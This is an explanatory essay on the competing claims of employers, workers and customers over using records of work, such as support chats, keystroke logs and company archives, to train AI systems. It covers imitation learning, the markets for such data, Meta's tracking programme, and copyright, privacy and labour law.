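# Who may use records of expert human work to train AI systems

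## Records of work and how AI systems learn from them

A record of work is any stored trace of a person doing a job, such as a finished report, a log of the keystrokes used to write it, or a recording of a customer's phone call. Organisations keep these records to bill clients, settle complaints and check performance. AI developers now also use them to train systems that do the same jobs or help people do them. This is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the record was made for. Employers, professionals, unions, AI developers and the general public all claim a say in whether to allow it, as do the patients, callers and clients who appear in the records. These claims conflict, and they are hard to judge without knowing what the records contain and what a model learns from them.

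### From a support call to a suggested reply

Suppose a small business owner phones the company that makes her accounting software because she can't log in. The company's phone system records the call, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. Other systems then add outcome labels, which are facts that show how a piece of work turned out, such as the length of the call, whether the agent solved the problem, and perhaps a satisfaction score from a survey afterwards. A firm that builds AI tools receives the transcript along with thousands of others. It picks out the calls of the company's best agents, or gives them more weight, and uses them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. When another customer can't log in some months later, a newly hired agent sees a reply suggested by the model and sends it.

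*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examines a system that worked in nearly this way at a Fortune 500 software company, though its records were text chats, which needed no transcription. The AI firm that built it fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on conversations labelled for resolution and handling time, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. It then trained the model further to favour replies that express empathy, point to the right technical document and avoid unprofessional language. The finished tool had learned, for instance, that "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" tends to go with good outcomes. Agents could ignore or edit its suggestions, and it made none on topics with too little training data. Access to the tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average.

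Because the labels recorded which conversations had ended well and who had conducted them, nobody at the AI firm had to write down what good support agents do. Such agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, and they know how to calm an angry customer. But a label covers only what the company already measures. A short call that the agent marks as solved may count as a success even if the customer rings back a week later. The outsourcing firms that employed many of the agents also did not consistently collect quality figures, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could calculate solved problems per hour for only some agents.

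Companies can also use recorded calls to give an AI agent information to look up. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) describes a system that searches old transcripts for questions customers keep asking, extracts each question with the human agent's answer, and assembles the pairs into a reference that a chatbot can consult. The system suits a company that never wrote help articles. The chatbot gets mostly the company's own information, such as how its refund policy works. Fine-tuning on top performers' chats captures their tone, timing and choice of question, which look much more like the agent's own skill. An agent who objects to fine-tuning may therefore have little reason to object to this system.

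### Products, process traces and encounters

Records of work come in three main kinds, and different people have a hand in each.

The most familiar record of work is the product itself, such as code, a legal brief or a clinical note. The worker writes it, and the employer assigns it, pays for it and usually stores it. The organisation that stores a record and controls access to it is called the record-holder. The patient, caller or client often supplies the facts in the record. Software vendors contribute templates and hosting, and sometimes their software drafts the record too. For example, an ambient scribe records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. An AI developer usually comes last, and collects and cleans what others have made. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) gives the example of NYUTron, a clinical model that its developers trained on ten years of notes by doctors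 and nurses at the hospital system NYU Langone.

A process trace is a record of how somebody did their work, rather than what they produced. It consists of keystrokes, edits, clicks and screen images. The worker generates it, often without thinking about it, but it exists only because an employer installed monitoring software and a vendor decided what that software would log. In Cullen and colleagues' survey of 1,039 full-time US workers, 65 percent said their employer monitored their computer activity and 26 percent said it recorded their screens. The people a worker serves appear in these traces by accident, when their files are open.

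The developer contributes more here, because a raw trace is nearly useless for training. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn traces into training examples for a computer-use agent, a model that operates software by clicking and typing. Its recording tool captures screen video and mouse and keyboard signals, and a single task can yield thousands of tiny events. Software merges these into a few meaningful actions, so that a string of key presses becomes "type this text", and pairs each action with an image of the screen just before it. For a click, the software uses an image from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the right button would reveal the answer. The dataset holds 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps.

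A developer may not need the keyboard log. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer a user's actions from consecutive screen images and applied it to ordinary internet videos of people using computers. An employer that has stored only screen video may therefore have collected a usable process trace unintentionally.

The recorded encounter is a conversation with a person served, like the login call or a doctor's consultation. It differs from the other two because the person served contributes up to half of it. The worker's words also make little sense without the other person's. "Can you check that caps lock is off?" is a good answer only to a particular complaint. The employer or hospital decides to record, and a vendor typically runs the phone system or the transcription. More than one company can fill the employer's role. Most of the agents Brynjolfsson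 and colleagues studied worked in the Philippines, some for the software company and others for its subcontractors, and the AI firm was a separate business.

Real archives mix all three kinds. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news agency, traces one fault through a company's systems. A ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause in a chat channel, an email gives the solution, and the code repository shows the repair. Together, these otherwise dull records show how a group of people got from a complaint to a fix.

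### What a model copies

Imitation learning means training a model to produce the action that a recorded person took in the same situation. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the archive becomes a long list of pairs. In each pair $s_i$ is a situation, such as the conversation so far, and $a_i$ is the action the person took next, such as the agent's reply. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, written $\theta$, to maximise

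$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains the idea behind it: how probable would the recorded actions be if the model had been acting in the expert's place? Multiplying the probabilities of all the actions together gives the answer, on the simplifying assumption that the pairs are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute and has its maximum in the same place.

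The formula has no term for how good an action was. Suppose an archive contains 100 chats that open with the same login problem. In 70 of them the agent sends a password-reset link at once, and in 30 the agent first asks what the error message says. If we ignore what the model learns from other situations, the sum is largest when the model gives the link a probability of 0.7 and the question 0.3, which are their shares in the data. This holds even if asking first solves twice as many problems. A tool that always displays its most probable reply will suggest the link every time.

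Outcome labels can change this by changing how much each record counts. If the agents who asked first are the top performers, and each of their chats counts three times, the effect is the same as if the archive held 90 questions and 70 links, and the probability of asking rises to about 0.56. So the people who set that multiplier and choose the performance measure behind it have much control over which workers the model resembles.

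Behavioural cloning assumes, as Santana notes, that the expert acts optimally. Records of ordinary work don't meet that standard, and Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, work out what follows. They describe an imperfect expert by the mixture

$$\pi^\star_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star + \eta\,\nu$$

in which the expert follows a good policy $\pi^\star$ most of the time but at each step, with probability $\eta$, does something drawn from a noise distribution $\nu$. With enough records, a model trained on the objective above comes close to this imperfect expert. Coming close to the good policy is far harder, because the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task. A rough calculation gives the flavour of the result. If one step in twenty goes wrong at random, about 13 percent of 40-step recordings contain no bad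 step. Of 200-step recordings, only about one in 28,500 is clean.

The problem becomes much more manageable if the model can attempt the task itself and the expert can say what they would do at each point it reaches. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the amount of interaction then grows only polynomially. Their experiments used arithmetic and school mathematics, so they are not direct evidence about office work. But the result matters for the dispute over records because developers can't get answers to new questions from a stored archive. The agent who took the login call may have left years ago. If she still works there, she could give answers that her old calls don't contain, but developers would be asking for her time rather than using her records. The theorem also concerns a learner with no information about outcomes, which gives developers another reason to value archives with outcome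 labels.

### Simulated workplaces

Developers can also use an archive to let an AI system practise tasks without copying a recorded worker at each step. Many computer-use agents are trained both ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual order, which is cloning from human demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries tasks, and training makes the behaviour in its better-scoring attempts more likely. Cloned agents do well on short tasks, but on long ones their errors compound, and the agents often lack practice in recovering from them.

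Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, built such a practice ground at Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. It simulates the support desk of a fictional online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 customers, orders, tickets and other items, and 23 tools for working with them. The agent receives a task, for instance to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund. When it has finished, a second language model checks the response against a list of criteria $C$ that human specialists wrote for that task, and the reward is the share of criteria met:

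$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[c \text{ satisfied}]$$

The agent attempts each task 16 times, and training favours the attempts that score above the rest of their group. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model GLM 4.6 fully met the criteria on 36.8 percent of the tasks held back for testing, up from 25.4 percent.

Here, specialists supply the human expertise by writing the criteria for judging the agent's work, and they know what the criteria are for. The agent is not trained to copy any recorded employee's actions, and it may find a solution that no employee ever used. A worker whose old emails are in the simulation can therefore hardly complain that the system is rewarded for acting as she did, but she can still object that the simulation contains her messages and information about the customers who wrote to her.

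It is an open question how much a real archive adds. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) reports that Surge buys the records of real companies to build what the industry calls reinforcement-learning gyms. Nick Heiner, who leads that work and co-authored the CORECRAFT paper, values chat histories for the variety and depth of their conversations. Real archives are also messy in ways that take a lot of work to invent. Mehta and colleagues had to deliberately add conflicting timestamps and incomplete records to their fictional shop.

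Yet agents can also learn from invented companies. *AgentMercury* (Jeong, 2026) generated 4,783 simulated business environments across 14 industries, and a small model's score on a test of office workflows rose from 12.3 to 15.7 after it practised in them. *AutoBuddy* (2026) generates an entire organisation, with mail, chat, calendars and files, to test agents. According to Newsroom America, no company has released a test that compares training on real company data with the alternatives. The fact that developers pay for archives is evidence that they expect a benefit, but it does not measure that benefit. Developers who say that there is no substitute for people's real records have yet to show it.

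### Tacit knowledge and the demand for private records

The public internet contains many finished products but few records of the steps that led to them. This mattered less when developers mainly wanted models that answer questions. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build practice environments for them. They found that demand for these environments had begun with mathematics and coding and was now growing fast in office workflows such as filing reports and navigating sales software. Very little of that office work happens in public. When Meta began to record its American employees' clicks and keystrokes in April 2026, it explained that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Data brokers go further and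 tell companies that public data is exhausted, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), though brokers have an obvious interest in the claim.

A developer could train an AI system on a company's manuals, but much of what a skilled person knows is tacit knowledge, know-how that they use but have not written down and often could not. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, describe the expert systems of the 1980s, which consisted of hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules that their builders drew from interviews with specialists. Specialists could describe only the rules they were aware of following, so the rules missed much of their tacit knowledge. The systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had limited commercial success.

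Her process trace can show more because it doesn't depend on her ability to explain what she does. It may show that she checks the customer's order before she searches the help pages, or that she rewrites the first line of every difficult email. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80 percent of respondents said they had at least some expertise in dealing with clients, managing projects or analysing data that their employer's documentation did not capture. People may well overestimate how much of their knowledge is undocumented, so the figure is better evidence that such knowledge is widespread than of how much there is.

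Traces are incomplete too, because they leave out the person's reasons. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs of screens and actions with no reasoning attached, it succeeded at only 4.4 percent of tasks on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. They then had another AI model write plausible reasoning for each step, including comments on the demonstrators' mistakes, and trained on the expanded records. Their best model reached 45.0 percent on a revised version of the test. It was also larger and had a better mix of training data, so the added reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference, though their separate tests found that it was an important part. The traces contained some of the demonstrators' tacit knowledge, but another model had to make it teachable by guessing what they had in mind.

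Developers can also ask people to demonstrate their work for training. Wang and colleagues recorded the screens of people who had signed consent forms and were performing tasks for the recording. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. People who give commissioned demonstrations know what they are for and can refuse or negotiate for more money. In a secondary use, the work was done before anyone thought of training a model on it, and the worker may never find out.

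### What "ownership" covers

People on every side of the dispute talk about who owns these records, but "owns" can mean at least four different things, and one can be true without the others.

Possession is a matter of fact, and the software company possesses the login call because the recording is on its servers. Its right to use the call is separate and can be narrow. For example, the company may be free to play the recording to trainees but not to train a model on it. A right to exclude others is the power to stop their use, and a person can have it without possessing the recording, as when a caller may insist that the company delete it. A right to be paid can also exist separately. A contract could give the agent a fee each time a developer trains on her calls but no power to refuse. Exclusion and payment matter so much because the company can sell a copy of a file and still keep what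 it needs for its own work. Spirit Airlines possessed its staff emails when Google bid for them in the airline's bankruptcy, but the flight attendants' union still objected to the sale.

Several bodies of law apply to these questions, but none covers all four. Copyright protects original expression such as code or the text of a brief, and the US rule on work made for hire treats the employer as the author of what employees create within their jobs. Cullen and colleagues point out that the rule was written for products like reports and designs, and that a log of someone's clicks is different. Trade secret law lets a company act against people who misappropriate valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Contracts with staff, customers and vendors settle much of what the general law leaves open. Data protection law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection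 Regulation, restricts what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, including using it for new purposes. US states with similar consumer laws often exempt employment data. Recording law governs whether anyone may record a conversation, and some US states require everyone on the line to consent. Labour law determines when an employer must bargain with a union over matters like these. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild used its bargaining power to win a contract that bars studios from training AI avatars on actors' film recordings without consent.

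## The employer's claim to records of paid work

The software company in the login example already possesses the recorded call. Employers in its position usually claim much more: that they may train a model on the call, sell a copy of it, stop others from using it and keep whatever it earns, all without asking the agent. They seldom spell out why, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The company pays the agent a wage, and the wage buys what she produces at work.
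2. The company supplies what she works with, including the phone system, the customers and the product they call about.
3. The company bears the liability. If she gives bad advice, the customer will complain to the company and, if it comes to that, sue it.
4. Whoever pays for work, supplies the means of doing it and bears the liability is entitled to whatever the work leaves behind, including recordings and logs.
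5. Whoever is entitled to a record may put it to new uses, even ones that nobody foresaw.

It follows that the company may train on the call or sell it to someone who will.

In much of business, employers already keep the later gains from work they have paid for. A company that pays an engineer to write a billing program can license it abroad five years later and owe her nothing more. Call centres have long used recordings of old calls to train new recruits, and an employer can fairly ask why training a model on the same calls should be different. The employer also bears most of the risk, because the engineer keeps her salary even if nobody buys the program. It therefore seems fair that the company should keep the gains when work proves more valuable than anyone expected.

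The employer also has a practical argument, which may be its best. A contract can't list every future use of a record, so somebody has to decide about the uses it leaves out. The chat archive of a 200-person company contains messages from all its employees and many former ones, and the messages make sense only together. If each person had a veto, one refusal could spoil the whole archive. This is a good reason to let one party decide, but not necessarily the employer, since a union or a trustee could also decide for everyone.

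### Copyright, secrecy and the employment contract

Under the rule on work made for hire, the employer is the author of what an employee creates as part of her job from the start, so she has no copyright to transfer. The two can agree otherwise only in writing. To decide whether work was part of her job, courts generally ask whether it is the kind of work the company hired her to do, whether she did it mostly during working hours and in the workplace, and whether she did it at least partly to serve the employer. Replies that a support agent types during her shift easily meet all three conditions.

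The rule doesn't cover everything in an employer's archives. It covers only the agent's half of a chat, because the customer isn't an employee. If supplying something necessary to the work creates a claim, as the second premise implies, the customer has one too. A freelance programmer normally owns the copyright in her code until she signs it over, so a start-up that used freelancers may not own everything in its repository. Many of the agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied worked for subcontractors, so the software company's rights in their chats would have depended on its contracts with those firms.

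Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company has tried to keep secret, even if the information has no author. A log of how the best agents trace a login fault could qualify, and so could a customer list. But the company can't sue a competitor who works out the same method independently.

Contracts often strengthen the employer's claim. Employers commonly have new staff sign an agreement that assigns their work to the company, and acknowledge a policy that lets the company monitor its computers and accounts. The acknowledgement helps the employer because US federal law restricts the interception of communications but makes an exception for consent. Many companies wrote these policies for security and quality control, so an employee could argue that she agreed to monitoring for those purposes and not for training AI. But an employer can usually change its policy and require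 staff to accept the new version as a condition of keeping their jobs.

American workers have little legal protection against employers selling records of their work. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, thinks employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, but says no federal law bans such sales, Newsroom America reports. Legislators in Washington state are promoting a bill that would ban these sales even after de-identification, the removal or alteration of details so that a record no longer points to a particular person. The bill's sponsor, Mary Fosse, agrees that the law currently favours the employer's claim. She complains that state law lets employers treat staff messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

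### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta acted on the claim in April 2026, when it began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on the work computers of its US employees. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally captured images of the screen. It ran on a designated list of applications and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers to capture mouse movements*, and Meta told staff they could "do their part to help by just doing their daily work". According to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, the list included hundreds of websites, among them LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack.

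Meta's stated reason was that its models were good at coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a larger aim in an internal memo, a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta promised to use the data only to train models and to keep it out of performance reviews.

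Unlike most records in this dispute, these were made for training, so Meta's employees knew their purpose, but they could not refuse. When one asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." He added that Gmail was on the approved list, so people with concerns might prefer not to check personal email at work. Meta did not extend the programme to Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections there. In the week the news broke, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

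Staff started a petition against the programme. In early June Meta told them they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The petition's supporters wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta paused the programme on 22 June because anyone at the company could read the collected data. The exposed material included transcriptions, employees' conversations and performance data and, by one account that HR Brew cites, one employee's tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 5 (mildest), according to Tom's Hardware, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data.

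By mid-September more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition and the programme was still suspended. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta had not cancelled the programme but had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings.

The leak weakens the premise that the company bears the liability, because a company's liability for bad work doesn't cover all the risks of recording it. Meta may have to answer for the failure, but the employee whose medical records were open to tens of thousands of colleagues would suffer much of the harm if one of them misused the information. The retreat to optional participation also suggests that Meta needed some cooperation from its staff, even though it had the laptops, the contracts and a favourable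 legal position.

### The market in company archives

An employer that doesn't train models can sell its records to a company that does. Brokers now approach businesses to arrange such sales, and WIRED reviewed some of their pitches. According to Newsroom America's summary of WIRED's reporting, the brokers offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages, support tickets and sometimes call transcripts, and one email mentioned a possible $2 million. One person involved predicted that such sales would become a more common source of company revenue than advertising. The fee figures come from people trying to persuade companies to sell, so they are poor evidence of what buyers pay.

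Failed start-ups provide better evidence, and the prices are much lower. SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, opened a marketplace called Asset Hub in April 2026. SimpleClosure's *Turn your startup assets into capital* lists two main products. One is source code, with its documentation and tests. The other is "workspace data", such as a team's messages, designs and tickets, which help buyers see "how work moved from idea to final output". The buyers include AI labs and builders of practice environments for AI agents. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that sellers typically received $10,000 to $100,000 that spring. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. One founder, Keelan Miskell, got about $25,000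 for the code of his crypto company and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data.

SmarterArticles describes two other companies involved in this trade. Sunset, a rival to SimpleClosure, values an archive by the company's headcount, its years in operation, the volume of data and how the team used its tools. The AI training company Turing runs a programme called Project Lazarus to buy the repositories, design documents and internal wikis of defunct start-ups. SpaceX, which owns the AI model Grok, has discussed similar purchases, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). A start-up's archive typically sells for far less than the $10 million that Google bid for the records of Spirit Airlines.

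SimpleClosure's founder, Dori Yona, writes in a post announcing the marketplace that an enormous amount of value "quietly disappears" when companies close. SimpleClosure argues that a sale lets founders and investors recover some of it. The proceeds typically go to senior creditors and investors rather than employees. If paying for work creates the claim, this is fair enough, because their money paid the wages. But the argument for the employer's claim also relied on the company's liability, and a company that has dissolved and paid out its assets has little left to compensate anyone. If someone's private messages leak from the archive two years later, the seller may exist only on paper. The buyer could promise to take on the liability, but the argument would then rely on the buyer's promise rather than the employer's liability.

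Google has also approached companies and individuals who are still in business. In a "confidential content offer pilot", it emailed selected Android app developers and offered to pay for their code, including abandoned prototypes and side projects. 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* reproduces the email, which does not state a price or mention artificial intelligence but links to a page on which Google discusses partnerships to improve its AI products. The developers would keep all their intellectual property and could sell the same code elsewhere, so Google was asking only for a right to use the code.

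Google's offer went to the person who did the work when an app had a single author, but a studio with employees can accept without asking its programmers, because their code is work made for hire. According to SmarterArticles, GitHub, which stores a large share of the world's code, said in March 2026 that it doesn't train on stored private repositories. An AI developer that wants that code therefore has to deal with whoever controls it, which gives the employer's legal claim to the code a cash value it didn't have before.

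### Clicks as copyrighted works

The work-made-for-hire rule determines who the author of a work is, but it applies only to material that qualifies for copyright. US copyright requires at least a little creativity, and in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical list of telephone subscribers had none, however much effort had gone into it. A list of clicks and times compiled automatically by monitoring software looks no more creative, which supports the distinction that Cullen and colleagues draw between such logs and ordinary work products.

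An employer may own the copyright in only part of a log. If a customer service agent's keystrokes spell out an email, the log contains a copy of the email, and her employer owns the copyright in that. Her pauses, the path of her pointer and the order in which she opened her windows are probably just facts about what she did, and US copyright doesn't protect facts. It also excludes methods and procedures, even when a protected work describes them. But developers often want a process trace for the method it records, such as checking the customer's order before searching the help pages. Copyright may therefore be weakest over the part of the record that is most useful for training.

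The employer can reply that it doesn't need copyright. If the log isn't a work, the agent has no copyright in it either. The company still has the only copy, and it can use contracts and trade secret law to control who else sees it. This is a good reply legally, but the company would then be claiming only that it has the record and that no rule prevents it from using it, not that it is the record's author. A legislature could pass such a rule, as the Washington bill would, without taking away anybody's copyright.

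### The skill that leaves with the worker

An employee who changes jobs may take her general skill and knowledge with her, even if she acquired them at her employer's expense. Courts have long treated this as a limit on trade secret law. A support agent who moves to a competitor can't bring the customer list, but she can calm an angry caller the way she learned to at her old job. Her old employer can't stop her from using that ability, so her wage evidently didn't buy it. When a developer fine-tunes a model on her chats, much of what the model picks up is her tone, her timing and her choice of questions. A critic can therefore say that when the company sells those chats, the sale includes skill that her wage didn't cover.

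The employer answers that the agent still has her skill. The rule protects her freedom to use it, and has never prevented a company from learning by watching her. Managers have always noted what their best people do and taught it to everyone else. That seems right about what the rule forbids. But the rule exists so that people can earn a living by moving between employers, and the employer's answer satisfies that purpose less well. If the company sells her chats to a developer, and the developer sells the resulting tool to every firm that might have hired her, she is still free to leave, but her skill may be worth less to those firms. A manager who teaches six new recruits doesn't lower the value of her skill across the whole industry.

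The same rule creates a problem for a company that wants to sell its archive. If the archive reveals secret methods, selling it endangers the secrecy that the company's legal protection depends on, because a model trained on it might repeat the methods to a competitor's staff. The company can demand confidentiality, but it has to trust the developer to train the model in a way that preserves it. If the archive shows only ordinary good practice, the sale is much safer, but the company has no secret to protect, and its employees may sell demonstrations of the same skills to anyone. A company that has closed avoids this problem because it has no business left for a competitor to damage, which may be one reason why so many of the known sellers are failed start-ups.

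The employer's claim seems much stronger when a worker sells the records. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. A contractor who uploads a former employer's spreadsheet may be infringing the company's copyright and revealing its secrets. Her right to use her own skill doesn't give her a right to the file. Many people who dislike companies selling their staff's emails would presumably still want a company to be able to stop such uploads.

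### Duties that ownership leaves in place

A company that owns the copyright in everything its staff wrote may still have to keep it confidential. A law firm owns the letters its lawyers write, but it must keep its clients' secrets. A start-up that signed a confidentiality agreement with a bank can't sell the bank's documents in its files.

Data protection law similarly gives workers rights that don't depend on who owns the record. Workers in Ireland can ask what data their employer collects about them, why, and how long it will keep it, and RTÉ advises them to use these rights against workplace monitoring. The rights also survive the company's failure. Constantin points out that in Europe, a failed company can't sell data it never had a right to. American law gives employees less protection, but it can hold a company to its promises to customers. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission sued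 Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, to prevent it from selling customer data that it had promised never to share. Newsroom America reports that Greg Ewing, a lawyer, considers the data of failed start-ups legally hazardous.

An employer can accept all of this and still claim to own the records, just as landlords own their buildings even though they must follow fire regulations. Sellers also say they deal with the problem before a sale. SimpleClosure, for example, promises to de-identify sensitive information and credentials in every dataset before licensing it. Privacy advocates, including Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), doubt this is enough. Her comments to WIRED appear in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*.

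Even perfect de-identification wouldn't release the start-up from its agreement with the bank, because the start-up promised to keep the contents secret, not just the names. The comparison with landlords therefore defends the employer's ownership but contradicts the last premise of the employer's argument, that whoever is entitled to a record may put it to any new use. The company has to find out what it promised, to whom, and which files the promise covers. A large company can give this job to its lawyers, but in a start-up that is closing, the only person who remembers the promises may be the founder who is trying to sell the archive.

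## The individual professional's claim to consent and payment

The support agent in the login example was paid for her shift, but nobody asked her permission to train a model on the recording of her call or paid her for that use. Many professionals, and some lawyers and economists, think an organisation should have to get a worker's permission before training on records of her work, and should pay her for it.

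*AI and Captured Capital* (Ajunwa, 2025) gives the fullest legal defence of this claim. It defines captured capital as data that firms take from workers, with or without their knowledge, as part of the employment bargain. The data is capital because a firm can profit by using or selling it, and captured because the firm gets it with an element of coercion. One example is the email archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Investigators collected the emails, and AI developers later used them as examples of how people write to each other, including to train Apple's Siri and Google's Smart Compose.

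Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) write in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that few employees would willingly train an apprentice whose job was to replace them, yet employees do this when a company builds an automation system from records of their expertise. On this view, a call-center agent's wage paid for the calls she answered, but not for a system that answers calls in her place.

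### Authorship, likeness and a fair share

People defend a professional's claim to consent and payment on at least three grounds: she made the record, she has a right to control her skill and likeness, and she deserves part of what the record earns. These grounds apply to different records and justify different remedies.

The argument from authorship goes back to John Locke, who held that people acquire property in things by mixing their labour with them. Ajunwa applies this to emails and body scans, arguing that the employer may supply the computer or the cameras, but there would be no data without the worker's labour. She concludes, however, that this approach falls short because someone would have to measure each worker's contribution to data that colleagues produced together.

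Ajunwa still has to deal with the rule on work made for hire, which she says covers finished products and not data about how people work. That is fair for process traces but not for the agent's typed replies, and even a trace that copyright doesn't cover isn't automatically the worker's property. She therefore adds that worker data is a factor of production, an input a firm can use repeatedly, and that the people who supply it keep a stake. But a company that sells a machine to a factory also supplies a lasting input, and it keeps no stake once the factory has paid. Her argument works only if the wage didn't already pay for the data, and the employer says it did.

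A legislature could settle the point differently. In Germany, an employee generally remains the author of what she writes, and her employer gets rights to use it (software is an exception). German law also entitles authors to separate payment when the other party to their contract starts using their work in a way that was unknown when they signed. A lawyer could at least argue that training a language model on a report from 2010 is such a use.

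A person can claim control over their likeness without having written anything. Ajunwa describes the case of a background actor. After a few days of shooting, the film studio sent her to a trailer, where a crew told her to show the cameras her scared face and her surprised face, and made a digital replica of her body. Nobody told her whether or how the studio would use it. She can object that the studio could now show her performing without her taking part. A fee wouldn't necessarily answer that objection, so a claim based on likeness supports a right to refuse.

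An individual professional's claim to consent and payment is strongest when the resulting model resembles that particular person. A voice actor clearly has a strong claim, and a senior lawyer might too if her firm fine-tuned a model on her letters alone. A support agent has a weaker claim, because the model blends her chats with thousands of others and no customer would recognise her in the result.

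A worker who claims a fair share argues only that the company has made money from her contribution in a way that her wage didn't reflect, so she doesn't need to show authorship or resemblance. This argument supports payment but not a veto, and the payments might be small. If a 50-person start-up sold its archive for $100,000, the top of the usual range, and divided all of it equally among its staff, each would get $2,000. At the bottom of the range, each would get $200. Neither sum is closely related to what an engineer would lose if the resulting model made her skill less valuable. An engineer at another company, whose messages nobody bought, could lose just as much. If the money should go to the people whom AI harms, both engineers have equally good claims, regardless of whose records the developer used.

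### Ajunwa's remedies

Ajunwa proposes three remedies, which a government could combine. One would treat worker data as a stake in the firm. Workers at each company would elect a data council to bargain over what data the company collects and how it uses them, without anyone having to decide who owns which file. She worries that council members may know little about AI and may accept quick money without seeing the later consequences. She also takes seriously the criticism that executives have strong incentives not to protect workers beyond what serves shareholders.

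Another remedy is licensing, ideally for a whole sector. Ajunwa's model is the agreement that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made in January 2024 with Replica Studios, an AI voice company. It sets minimum rates for recording sessions and requires further pay based on how many lines a project uses, due by the day the project becomes public. Performers can keep their licensed voices out of new works. A developer also needs a performer's express written consent to use existing recordings, a protection against secondary use that the support agent lacks. But actors had a union that could strike for 118 days. Ajunwa points out that no union represents all the workers whose data firms capture, and that few unions cross borders.

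Ajunwa's last proposal is a guaranteed income for workers whom AI displaces. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, would ask its member states to tax companies that automate, and the money would go into a worldwide fund. This would address the claim to a fair share without anyone having to put a price on a chat log, but it would not address the claim to consent, because nobody would have to ask the agent's permission. Ajunwa admits that winning support for the proposal would be hard and that no country has yet provided a good national model.

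### A property right in expertise

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies to steer AI towards making human skills more valuable, including one against "expertise theft". They reject the assumption that people whose work trains a competing system should get nothing, though they don't regard all AI training as theft. They want legal frameworks that support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. One of their arguments is that people have less incentive to spend years acquiring expertise if a company can copy it as soon as they have it.

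They don't say what such a right would cover, and it is hard to see where it would stop. Thousands of support agents know to ask what the error message says. If the few whose chats a developer happened to use had a right in that skill, it would reward them for common knowledge and might let them stop others from using it. Copyright avoids this problem by leaving methods free, and patent law by requiring that an invention be new. A right in the record would be more workable than a right in the skill. A developer would need an agent's permission to train on her chats, but anyone could still learn to ask about the error message.

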